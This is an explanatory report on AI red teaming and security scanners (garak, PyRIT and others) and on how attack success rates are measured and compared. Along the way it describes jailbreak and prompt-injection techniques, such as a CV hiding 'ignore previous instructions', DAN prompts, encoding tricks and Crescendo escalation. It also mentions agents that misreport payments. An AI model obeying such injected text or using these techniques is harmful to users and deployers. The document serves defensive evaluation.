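# AI security testing tools and structured red teaming: what they can and cannot measure

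## What are AI security testing and structured red teaming?

AI security testing means attacking an artificial intelligence system to learn whether a malicious person could make it misbehave. The systems tested are mostly large language models (the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants) and the applications that companies build on them. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its developer usually trains it further to refuse certain requests, but that training leaves gaps, which testers try to find.

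Much of this work is called red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, with the authority of its owner or an evaluator, to find how it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines it as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods, to find flaws". In practice, the structure varies widely. Someone who types odd requests into a chatbot for an afternoon might get a startling reply, which shows that a flaw exists. But without a record of what else they tried, they can't tell how common the flaw is. Structured red teaming has written goals, rules, success criteria and records, so testers can count and compare their results.

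### What testers attack, and how

The target is the system that receives the attacks, and two tests of the same model can have different targets. The simplest target is the bare model, with nothing between the tester's prompt and the reply. A deployed application has more parts. A bank's assistant, for example, may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the designer places before the user's input), filters that block some questions and answers, a store of documents to search, and tools that send email or move money. Such an application can inherit the model's weaknesses, as NIST points out, and add some of its own. A filter may block a reply that the bare model would have given, but a tool may let a foolish reply trigger a payment. Settings are also part of the target. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) include the system prompt,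 the limit on reply length and the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot trained never to write insults may refuse when a user asks for some, but write a page of them when the user asks for a scene in which two pirates quarrel. Many jailbreaks are more mechanical. Chouldechova and colleagues describe attacks that add a line telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", or that rewrite the request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

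Prompt injection works by placing instructions in the material a model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the application joins the recruiter's instructions and the CV into one text, and the model has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. Database queries had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers learned to fix by keeping commands and data separate. David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fixed as completely.

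People confuse the two attacks often enough that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. NIST's terms don't make the distinction much clearer, because NIST calls the CV trick "indirect" prompt injection and also recognises a "direct" kind, in which the user types the overriding instructions. The term "prompt injection" on its own is best kept for the indirect kind, because there the user is normally the victim of somebody else's attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

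"AI red teaming" can mean attacking an AI system to test it, or using AI to attack ordinary software and networks. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a literature survey, notes both senses and then reviews AI as a means of attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) mixes the two, starting with ransomware and the defence of company networks and moving on to chatbot jailbreaks. Which sense applies depends on the target. A language model that looks for bugs in a web server is a security tool, while one that writes jailbreaks for another language model is part of an AI security test, because the target is an AI system.

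### From war games to success rates

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army used in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red. Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems as an outside attacker would. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose. These teams produced lists of weaknesses to repair. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who believe they are facing an audit share less about their vulnerabilities.

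Red teaming of language models kept this search for examples, but researchers began reporting numbers early on. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search in three steps. One language model wrote questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) picked out the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then sorted the failures into groups and found, for example, that the chatbot was reciting discriminatory jokes from its training data. They also trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive replies. Its most aggressive version drew them over 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The rate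 rose more than tenfold because the questions changed, while the chatbot stayed the same.

Later that year, Anthropic used human attackers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers and published 38,961 of their attacks. After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how well they had done at getting the model to say something bad. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They wanted the exercise to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful output all at once. The first two aims are in tension, because following promising leads to new failures changes the procedure, which needs to stay steady to measure a rate.

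By 2023 red teaming had become a matter of public policy. The hacker conference DEF CON hosted a very large public exercise, and the US executive order on AI then in force mentioned red teaming eight times. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it or how to judge its success. They argued that the term covered too many practices to reassure anyone, and that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". All six exercises did find harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to hold back the model.

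Rates have since become the usual way to report results. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from the main academic venues and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Their search may have missed industry reports, so the proportion describes published research better than industry practice. Majumdar and colleagues do not welcome the trend. They see red teaming as a way to question a project's assumptions from its conception onward, and regard searching a finished model for bad replies as a small part of the job.

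### Four forms of testing

The most automated form of testing is a scanner run, in which a program sends many adversarial prompts to a target system and scores the replies itself. NVIDIA's open-source scanner *garak* probes for prompt injection, jailbreaks, toxic text and data leakage, among other things, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Scanners differ in how much their attacks adapt to the target, but all of them make it easy to rerun a large test after every change to an application.

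With a fixed benchmark, researchers send the same published set of requests to every system. AdvBench, the set that Wan and colleagues found reused most often, contains 520 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse. If testers send the requests unchanged, the test is static, meaning that the attacks are not adapted to the system being tested. Testers can also treat each behaviour as a goal and use any jailbreak method to pursue it. Two papers may therefore both report results "on AdvBench" despite using quite different attacks.

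An expert exercise gives specialists a brief and time to explore. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team imitates real attacks on whole products, including the parts around the model that benchmarks of bare models leave out. The time allowed varies widely. Two of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied reportedly included six or seven months of red teaming before release, whereas crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Even short sessions with people can contradict a static test. Earlier static evaluations at Anthropic had suggested that prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless was an effective safeguard. But Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack models prompted this way and found them not significantly harder to attack than plain ones.

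Public competitions open red teaming to outsiders, usually for prizes. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI's real-world effects, presents public red teaming as a complement to expert work that widens the range of risks tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a large competition on the Gray Swan Arena, a website where participants attack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The UK AI Security Institute and leading developers sponsored it, and 464 people attacked 13 models. The contest has become a regular event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and in several months of 2026.

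### The attack success rate and the judge

All four forms can produce an attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If a tester sends ten prompts to a chatbot and three of the replies count as successes, the ASR is 30%.

Something has to decide which replies count, and that is the judge. It may be a rule that looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that", a language model with instructions for grading, or a person. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge *J* looks at a prompt *P* and the reply *R* and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For *n* attempts,

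$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

The formula is only an average, so the difficult parts are *J* and the choice of prompts. Wan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *J* using a model that, under attack, answers a request for fake news with a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A word-matching rule counts this reply as a success because it detects no refusal. A human reader may well decide that the joke could not plausibly harm anyone and count it as a failure. If that reply is one of the three successes in the ten-prompt test, the ASR is 30% by the rule and 20% by the reader's judgment.

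The success rate also depends on the denominator. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could try an attack and read the reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* reports 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks, which is a success rate of 12.8% per submission or 3.2% per try. Some reports count attack goals instead of attempts, which can also change the rate. If the ten prompts were five phrasings each of two requests, and all three successes came from the first request, the success rate would be 30% per attempt but 50% per goal.

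### What a mature practice would need

Engineers and doctors routinely rely on measurements without redoing the science behind them. People could rely on AI security test results in the same way only if six conditions were met.

1. An agreed definition of what the number measures. Precision alone is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe: the definition is perfectly clear and has nothing to do with safety. The extent to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure is its validity.

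2. Known error rates. A judge can miss real successes and can record false ones. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in twenty, a system that never misbehaves will still show an ASR of about 5%, and a reader who does not know the judge's error rate will take that for a weakness.

3. Repeatable results. Because chance usually enters into a model's choice of words, a prompt that fails today may succeed tomorrow. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an ASR belongs to the session that produced it and suggest repeating the run several times. The extent to which repetition gives the same result is reliability, and a test can be highly reliable without being valid, as the hibiscus test would be.

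4. Comparable results. No medical journal would accept a comparison of three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, to borrow an analogy from Chouldechova and colleagues. Likewise, two success rates can rank two systems only if they measure the same thing under conditions that make the comparison fair.

5. Stated coverage. Testers should say which harms, languages, tools and kinds of attacker they tried, and which they left out. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers short of time kept to areas where success came easily, so that harder areas could go entirely untested. A single overall rate would hide that.

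6. Common reporting rules. A reader needs to know at least the version of the model, the safeguards in place, the access and resources that the attackers had, and the criterion of success. Feffer and colleagues put these into a bank of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including whether somebody else could reproduce it.

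## How do the testing tools work, and how far along are they?

Most scanners share one design. One component supplies the attacks, a judge rules on each reply, and the program adds up the verdicts. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes this design, based on a trial of four scanners. The names of the parts vary by tool. The judge is called a "detector" in NVIDIA's garak and a "scorer" in Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool).

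### One scan, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to scan the chatbot that answers its customers' questions. The tester first chooses the kinds of attack. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak now has more than 190 "probes", which look for weaknesses such as revealing the system prompt or recommending software packages that don't exist. Unless the tester selects some of them, garak runs every active probe, so the bank tests for whatever weaknesses garak's contributors have written probes for. Other tools are narrower. Meta's CyberSecEval mainly tests whether a model writes insecure or malicious code, which matters more for a coding assistant than for a bank's chatbot.

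The scanner can then load prompts from a fixed collection or have a language model write them during the scan. Much of garak is a library of fixed prompts from published research, including the "DAN" jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character who can "do anything now". CyberSecEval starts from a database of insecure code. In one kind of test, it shows the model the ten lines before a known mistake and checks whether the model repeats the mistake.

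Giskard, from a company of the same name, can tailor its prompts to the application. The tester describes the application, one language model turns the description into safety requirements, and another writes prompts that might make the application violate them. For the bank, one requirement might be never to tell a customer someone else's balance. Promptfoo also writes attacks for a given application. Such prompts suit the target better than a fixed list, which also becomes less effective as developers train their models against it. But a second scan may use different prompts, so the score may change even if the target hasn't.

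Many scanners can also translate, paraphrase or encode a prompt before sending it. These rewriting steps are called "buffs" in garak and "converters" in PyRIT. Testing with them can make a weak model look secure. In an example from NVIDIA, only two kinds of encoding worked against an early OpenAI model called text-babbage-001, while the more recent ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model was probably too weak to decode the messages. If the bank's assistant resists encoded attacks for the same reason, those attacks may succeed more often when the bank upgrades to a better model.

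The scanner needs a connection to the target to send its prompts. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. PyRIT can also hold a whole conversation, in which one language model plays the attacker and tries, for example, to get the target to provide a program that secretly records keystrokes. Another model judges the target's answer. If the attack hasn't worked yet, the attacking model uses the answer to try a different approach. Microsoft supplies several ready-made strategies for PyRIT, including Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually.

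The scanner garak writes each prompt, reply and verdict to a report file and copies the successful attacks to a separate "hit log", while PyRIT stores its conversations in a database. With these records, a tester can check the verdicts by hand or apply a different judge to the same replies. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for building evaluations, includes tools that the institute also calls "scanners", but these search the logs of earlier tests and don't attack anything.

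The tools differ most in how they judge results. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 82% of garak's built-in judges as rule-based, meaning that they look for set words or patterns. It also reports that the verdicts in 22 of 25 attack categories depended noticeably on the choice of judge. PyRIT relies mainly on language models, which can return true or false or a score on a scale. CyberSecEval searches code the target writes for known mistakes, such as the use of *strcpy*, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits in the space available. AgentDojo, a research framework from ETH Zurich, can judge an attack without interpreting the reply. It gives an AI agent a simulated mailbox or bank account, hides hostile instructions in the data, and then checks whether, for instance, the agent transferred money.

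### Adding up the score

Suppose garak sends the bank's assistant five prompts, collects five replies to each, and finds one success in each set of five. The plain success rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%. But every prompt worked at least once, so the share of prompts that succeeded within five attempts is 100%. According to its *Reporting* page, garak prints both figures and calls the larger one "hit@5". The page argues for the larger figure on the grounds that an attacker can keep retrying and needs only one success.

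If there are at least 30 replies, garak also gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. The interval accounts for the judge's errors only if somebody has measured them. Otherwise it is calculated as if the judge were perfect, and it may be much too narrow.

Some attacks are left out of the total because the target crashed or the judge couldn't score the reply. In a small test, this can change the success rate a lot. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, the manual for another testing tool, gives an example in which three attacks succeeded, two failed and one ended in an error. The tool leaves out the error and reports a success rate of 60%. If it counted all six attacks, the rate would be 50%.

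garak also grades a target against a "bag" of other models. garak's *Calibration* page explains that the bag contains recent models of various sizes, mostly ones whose weights anyone can download, with no more than two from any one provider. For each pair of probe and judge, garak computes a Z-score:

$$Z = \frac{p - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *p* is the target's pass rate (the share of attacks that failed), and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the pass rates in the bag. If the models in the bag withstand 40% of the attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the bank's assistant withstands 55%, the assistant's Z-score is 1.5. That counts as much better than average, even though 45% of the attacks succeeded. The grade can also change when the maintainers update the bag, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

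### Who owns the tools

Large AI companies own several of the best-known tools, though academics and a government institute have built others.

| Tool | Maker | Usual source of attacks | Usual way of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Library of probes | Mostly word and pattern rules |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Prompt sets and attacking models | Mostly language models |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Prompts written for the application | Rules and language models |
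| Giskard | Giskard | Fixed prompts and prompts written for the application | Rules and language models |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | Database of insecure code, jailbreak prompts | Code-analysis rules |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Chosen by the tester | Chosen by the tester |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | Instructions hidden in simulated data | Check of what the agent did |

Promptfoo changed hands most recently. It began in 2024 as an open-source framework for comparing prompts and later grew into a commercial testing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes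 Promptfoo as now part of OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the tool open source and keep supporting other providers' models. They said 130,000 developers use it each month.

A company that builds agents on Frontier may therefore get its model, platform and security test from the same supplier. Microsoft has a similar arrangement. Its commercial AI Red Teaming Agent uses PyRIT's attack strategies, and Microsoft's own evaluation service, which customers pay for, determines whether the attacks succeeded (Microsoft, 2025). NVIDIA tests its own models with garak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company calling garak a "highest-priority assessment of models before release", but gives NVIDIA no credit for open-ended red teaming by third parties. The assessors reasoned that garak catalogues known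 types of weakness, whereas they wanted qualified outsiders to look for new ones.

Who owns a testing tool can affect its results even if no one cheats. The owner decides which attacks to add first, which ones run by default and which judge comes with them, and it knows its own products' weaknesses better than other people's. Open code helps somewhat because an outsider can read garak's prompts and rules and run them on an NVIDIA model, but the outsider would still be using attacks NVIDIA chose. An independent test needs someone other than the developer to choose the attacks, run them and check the verdicts.

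Results from two tools aren't always independent. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes a family of encoding attacks in PyRIT that was inspired by garak, and Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* reports that PyRIT 1.0.0 added other techniques from garak, including web injection. If neither PyRIT nor garak finds a weakness to these attacks, the two tools may have run much the same test.

### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

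In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran four open-source scanners (garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval) against four language models, in what they believed to be the first hands-on comparison of several such tools. Together the scanners had about 35 partly overlapping types of attack, which the researchers sorted into five groups. "Gradient-based" attacks use a model's internal workings to find text that defeats it. "Context and continuation" attacks mostly exploit a model's biases, for instance about ethnicity or religion. The table gives the success rates reported by each scanner's own judge, rounded to whole percentages.

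| Scanner | Attack group | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 48% | 36% | 51% | 50% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 23% | 21% | 25% | 11% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 74% | 46% | 82% | 65% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
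| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 31% | 9% | 19% | 45% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 26% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 10% | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

In the jailbreak rows, Command R's success rate is 73% with garak and 8% with PyRIT, although both figures have the label "jailbreak". Command R has the highest rate of the four models with garak but close to the lowest with PyRIT, where Mistral Small has the highest. Buyers could therefore have chosen different models depending on which scanner they relied on.

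Coverage was also uneven. None of the scanners covered all five groups, and garak supplied 3,947 of the roughly 5,500 prompts. Its context and continuation group alone made up more than half of the total. This imbalance affects any overall score. On Command R, garak's success rate is about 37% when all its attempts are pooled, because the large group had a low rate, but the plain average of its four groups is about 55%.

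Brokman and colleagues concluded that garak's attacks were of the highest quality because they succeeded most often. But a high success rate can also result from easy goals or a judge that counts failed attacks as successes. PyRIT's low rates partly reflect how the researchers implemented its attacks, since some came only as instructions for building them. The code generation rows compare different things, because garak prompts models for malware, whereas many of CyberSecEval's tests check for careless programming.

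To check the judges, the researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. The largest "margin of error" they report is 26%, for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R, which they say corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. That is the worst case in the study, so the 37% figure should not be applied to scanners in general. However, the researchers left out every reply whose outcome was unclear. Real scans include such replies, and judges probably do worse on them.

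Some mistakes came from rules that looked for specific text. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply that included the phrase "willing to make unethical content". Another looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the reply left out the colon. Language models used as judges made different mistakes. In one case, the target model gave two answers to a question about hiding one's digital tracks, a refusal followed by detailed advice. The judge detected the advice but rated the reply safe on the grounds that any refusal was enough.

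The study found PyRIT and Giskard, which rely more on language models as judges, the most reliable overall. This finding is uncertain because several of the published margins are below 1% and can't be simple shares of wrong labels. The researchers labelled only 45 cases for PyRIT's conversations, so one mistake would be 2.2%, yet two of the margins are 0.1% and 0.2%. Some samples also didn't fit their groups, such as the labelled prompts for garak's code generation group, which came partly from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection meant to provoke toxic language. The study is good evidence that judges made many errors in 2024, but not of which scanner made the fewest.

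### What has changed since 2024

garak and PyRIT have both grown a great deal. Brokman and colleagues described garak as mainly a set of fixed attacks with fixed rules. Version 0.18.0, current in early December 2026, also has probes that adapt to the target's replies, along with some for images, audio and agents. PyRIT dates from February 2024, when Microsoft (2024) released it as a framework for automating red teaming. It reached version 1.0.0 in July 2026 and has since reached 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page now offers a command-line scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand, as well as the original programming framework.

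But the number of probes is a poor guide to coverage. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probe in garak, usually with one to five probes in each. The four probes in the "phrasing" category differed in the grammatical tense of the request, so they add much less coverage than four unrelated attacks would.

Both projects have also begun to measure their judges. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page describes tests of its judges against replies that people and language models have labelled. The tests measure a judge's precision (the share of its reported successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that it finds). Not every judge has been tested yet. PyRIT lets users compare their own judge with human labels and see the accuracy figures beside the results of a scan (Microsoft, 2026). Brokman and colleagues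 had proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for judges, and that a scanner that missed it for some weakness should not qualify to test for that weakness.

A newer garak feature checks what the target does when nobody attacks it. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* page distinguishes the technique of an attack from the behaviour it tries to produce. In one example, the technique is to reminisce about a dead relative who used to recite Windows 11 activation codes as a lullaby, and the behaviour is giving out the codes. If a model gives them out 30% of the time when the user simply asks, and 32% of the time after the story, the story made little difference. Without that comparison, a tester can't tell an effective attack from a model that would have complied anyway. garak's developers called the feature "experimental and incomplete" in July 2026.

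### Connecting a scanner to a real application

Scanning a bare model is fairly easy because the large providers accept prompts in standard formats. But a bank's assistant may sit behind a login page and use its own message format. In September 2026, Geoff Walton, who tests applications for the security firm TrustedSec, recalled in *LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026) that a year earlier a tester had to write adapters before PyRIT or a similar framework could connect to a client's application. He finds that newer tools often need only a little work on the request format, but that the job is "still not exactly point-and-click". Walton was presenting a small tool of his own, so he had some reason to emphasize what the larger ones lack, though he also praises several of them.

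Logins cause trouble throughout a scan because the scanner has to obtain an access token (a temporary pass that proves the user has logged in), keep the session open and detect when the token expires. Suppose the bank's tester sends 100 prompts, the session expires after 60, and 12 of those 60 succeeded. The true success rate is 20%. The other 40 prompts all receive a page asking the user to log in. A judge that looks for harmful content counts these as failed attacks and reports 12%, while a judge that treats anything other than a refusal as a success reports 52%.

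The scanner can also end up testing a different layer of the application than the tester intended. Walton warns that messages in the wrong format may never reach the part that the tester meant to attack. The application might reject them before the model reads them, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the attacks. If the tester instead connects straight to the model, the test bypasses the bank's filters. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* allows either a bare model or a model with its guardrails as the target, so testers have to report which one they chose.

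Chat services increasingly send replies through WebSockets, connections that stay open so that text can arrive bit by bit. Walton's tool originally couldn't handle these, but he has added a converter for them. garak and PyRIT also support WebSockets, and PyRIT can operate a web browser, which makes it easier to test the application as a customer would see it. However, some clients require all testing to take place on a machine they provide, perhaps without internet access. Testers may be unable to install or run a scanner there if it needs many other programs or an outside model.

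PyRIT also requires skill. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that users must know which attacks suit a target and how to combine the converters. That paper presents a competing product, which takes instructions in ordinary English. But *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents no rival tool and also found that beginners had a lot to learn. Even choosing the attacking model takes work, since many commercial models refuse to write attacks. Microsoft's newer scanner and graphical interface may have made PyRIT easier to use since the Alliance's assessment appeared in June.

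### Agents and repeated runs

The tools cover AI agents least well. An ordinary chatbot can do harm only through what it writes, so the reply is most of the evidence. If the bank's assistant can also move money, it may refuse a request after making the payment, or claim to have made a payment that never went through. The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT judged the text of replies and could not by itself observe which tools an agent had used, what it had stored in its memory or how several agents acted together. A tester had to connect PyRIT to the agent's own logs to see these. The Alliance's assessment used names from older versions of PyRIT, so some details may be out of date.

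AgentDojo avoids this problem by checking the state of its simulated accounts, but the simulation is not the bank's own system. Commercial products are moving in the same direction. Microsoft (2025) added tests for prohibited actions, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection to its AI Red Teaming Agent. According to *AVISE* (2026), which introduces another testing framework, existing tools work within their own narrow scope and may not perform as expected outside the laboratory.

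One reason to run a test many times is that the target's replies vary by chance. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team, lists such repetition among the benefits of automation. When a language model writes the attacks, they vary by chance too. The attacking model may find a good approach in one run and miss it in the next, or refuse to take part. Strands Agents classes an attack as an error if the attacking model refused its role and the messages it did send achieved nothing, so refusals can reduce the number of attacks counted without lowering the success rate.

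Updates to the scanner can also change the score. Suppose the bank scans its assistant in June, adds a filter and scans again in December with the latest garak. The filter, new probes and new judging rules may all have changed the score. To isolate the filter's effect, the tester has to run the same version of the scanner, with the same prompts and judge, several times with the filter on and several times with it off.

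## What quantity does an attack success rate estimate?

Suppose the bank's tester runs those repeated scans and finds that 12% of attacks succeed without the filter and 8% with it. The bank wants to know whether the filter will protect customers from attackers whose prompts the tester never tried. It can't tell that from these rates alone, because they describe only the attacks in the scans.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this step with one doctors take after a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, doctors treat those figures as estimates of survival among future patients. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Calling the new treatment "superior" takes a further judgment, because it might have worse side effects or cost too much. Similarly, someone who calls one AI system safer than another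 based on their attack success rates is inferring the results of attacks that nobody has run, and assuming that this kind of success is what matters for safety.

### The threat model behind the number

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack on the system succeeds. That probability has no definite value until someone specifies which attacks are included and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore define it through a threat model, which consists of success criteria, a distribution of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

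For the bank's assistant, the success criteria might cover any reply that reveals another customer's real balance, but not a reply that invents one. The distribution of goals says how often the attacker pursues each aim, such as reading a balance or starting a payment. The conditions say what the attacker has and knows: perhaps an ordinary customer's login, ten messages a day and no view of the system prompt. For an attacker with a single attempt, the attack success probability is

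$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(P); P) = 1\right].$$

Here *P* is a harmful request picked at random from the distribution of goals *D*, *L* is the target system, and *s* equals 1 if the reply meets the success criteria and 0 if it doesn't. The function *s* represents the verdict of an ideal expert. Testers use a judge instead, and its mistakes can make the measured rate differ from α.

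The mix of goals can change the overall success rate a great deal, as the uneven sizes of garak's attack groups did. If requests for balances succeed 5% of the time and requests for payments succeed 30% of the time, the overall rate is 10% when four in five requests are for balances and 25% when four in five are for payments.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of harm. A model that complies with more of a benchmark's "adult content" requests than its "hate" requests is not necessarily more vulnerable to the former, because the people who wrote the requests had no common scale of difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a novice's exam in one subject and a graduate's exam in the other. The comparison would mean more if both sets of requests came from real use of the system, because the rates would then show which kind of request the system complies with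 more often in practice.

Two success rates support a comparison of systems or attacks if their estimands are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call "conceptual coherence", and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Using the same procedure for both rates doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, if a developer has trained the new version of a model on a benchmark's prompts, the benchmark no longer measures what it measured for the old version. Conversely, a fair test of a Canadian chatbot needs different prompts in English and French, but it should use the same definition of harm for both.

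None of this applies to a red team that only wants to show that a flaw exists.

### One attempt or many

The number of attempts is the condition that most often makes success rates incomparable. The one-shot rate is the success rate when each goal gets a single attempt. The best-of-*K* rate, like garak's hit@5, is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in *K* attempts. If each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

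$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a 2023 comparison of two attack methods by Huang and colleagues. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps to make the model more likely to comply. "Generation exploitation", Huang and colleagues' own method, leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

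The published comparison used one reply to each request for GCG, generated with the final string, but 392 replies for generation exploitation, 8 at each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the request counted as a success if the judge agreed. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. An attack that worked equally often on every request could reach 0.89 with a success rate of only about 0.56% per try. We therefore can't tell from the published figures which method is stronger per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from different stages of its 500 steps.

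They also repeated the generation exploitation experiment, this time with 49 replies to each request at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to a little above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but the best-of-49 rate rose because even a small chance of success per try makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

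Repetition alone can raise the success rate of plain requests to nearly that of a sophisticated jailbreak. In a study of 17 jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified requests only once, as a baseline. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to this model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88%, plus or minus 4 percentage points, and most of the others scored below 60%.

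The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. A temperature of 2.0 makes replies very random, and users of an ordinary chat window usually can't set it. Some of the requests also weren't clearly harmful. Still, a researcher who tests a new jailbreak with 50 attempts should show that it beats 50 repeats of the plain request. Otherwise, the repetition may explain most of the result.

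### Other quantities with the same name

Many researchers call the best-of-*K* rate "Top-1", but some use that name for the success rate of the single best attack. Suppose a tester tries two jailbreak templates on ten requests. Template A works on requests 1 to 5 and template B on requests 4 to 7. The average success rate per attempt is 45%, the better template has a rate of 50%, and 70% of the requests succeed with at least one template. A paper could report any of these figures as "the attack success rate".

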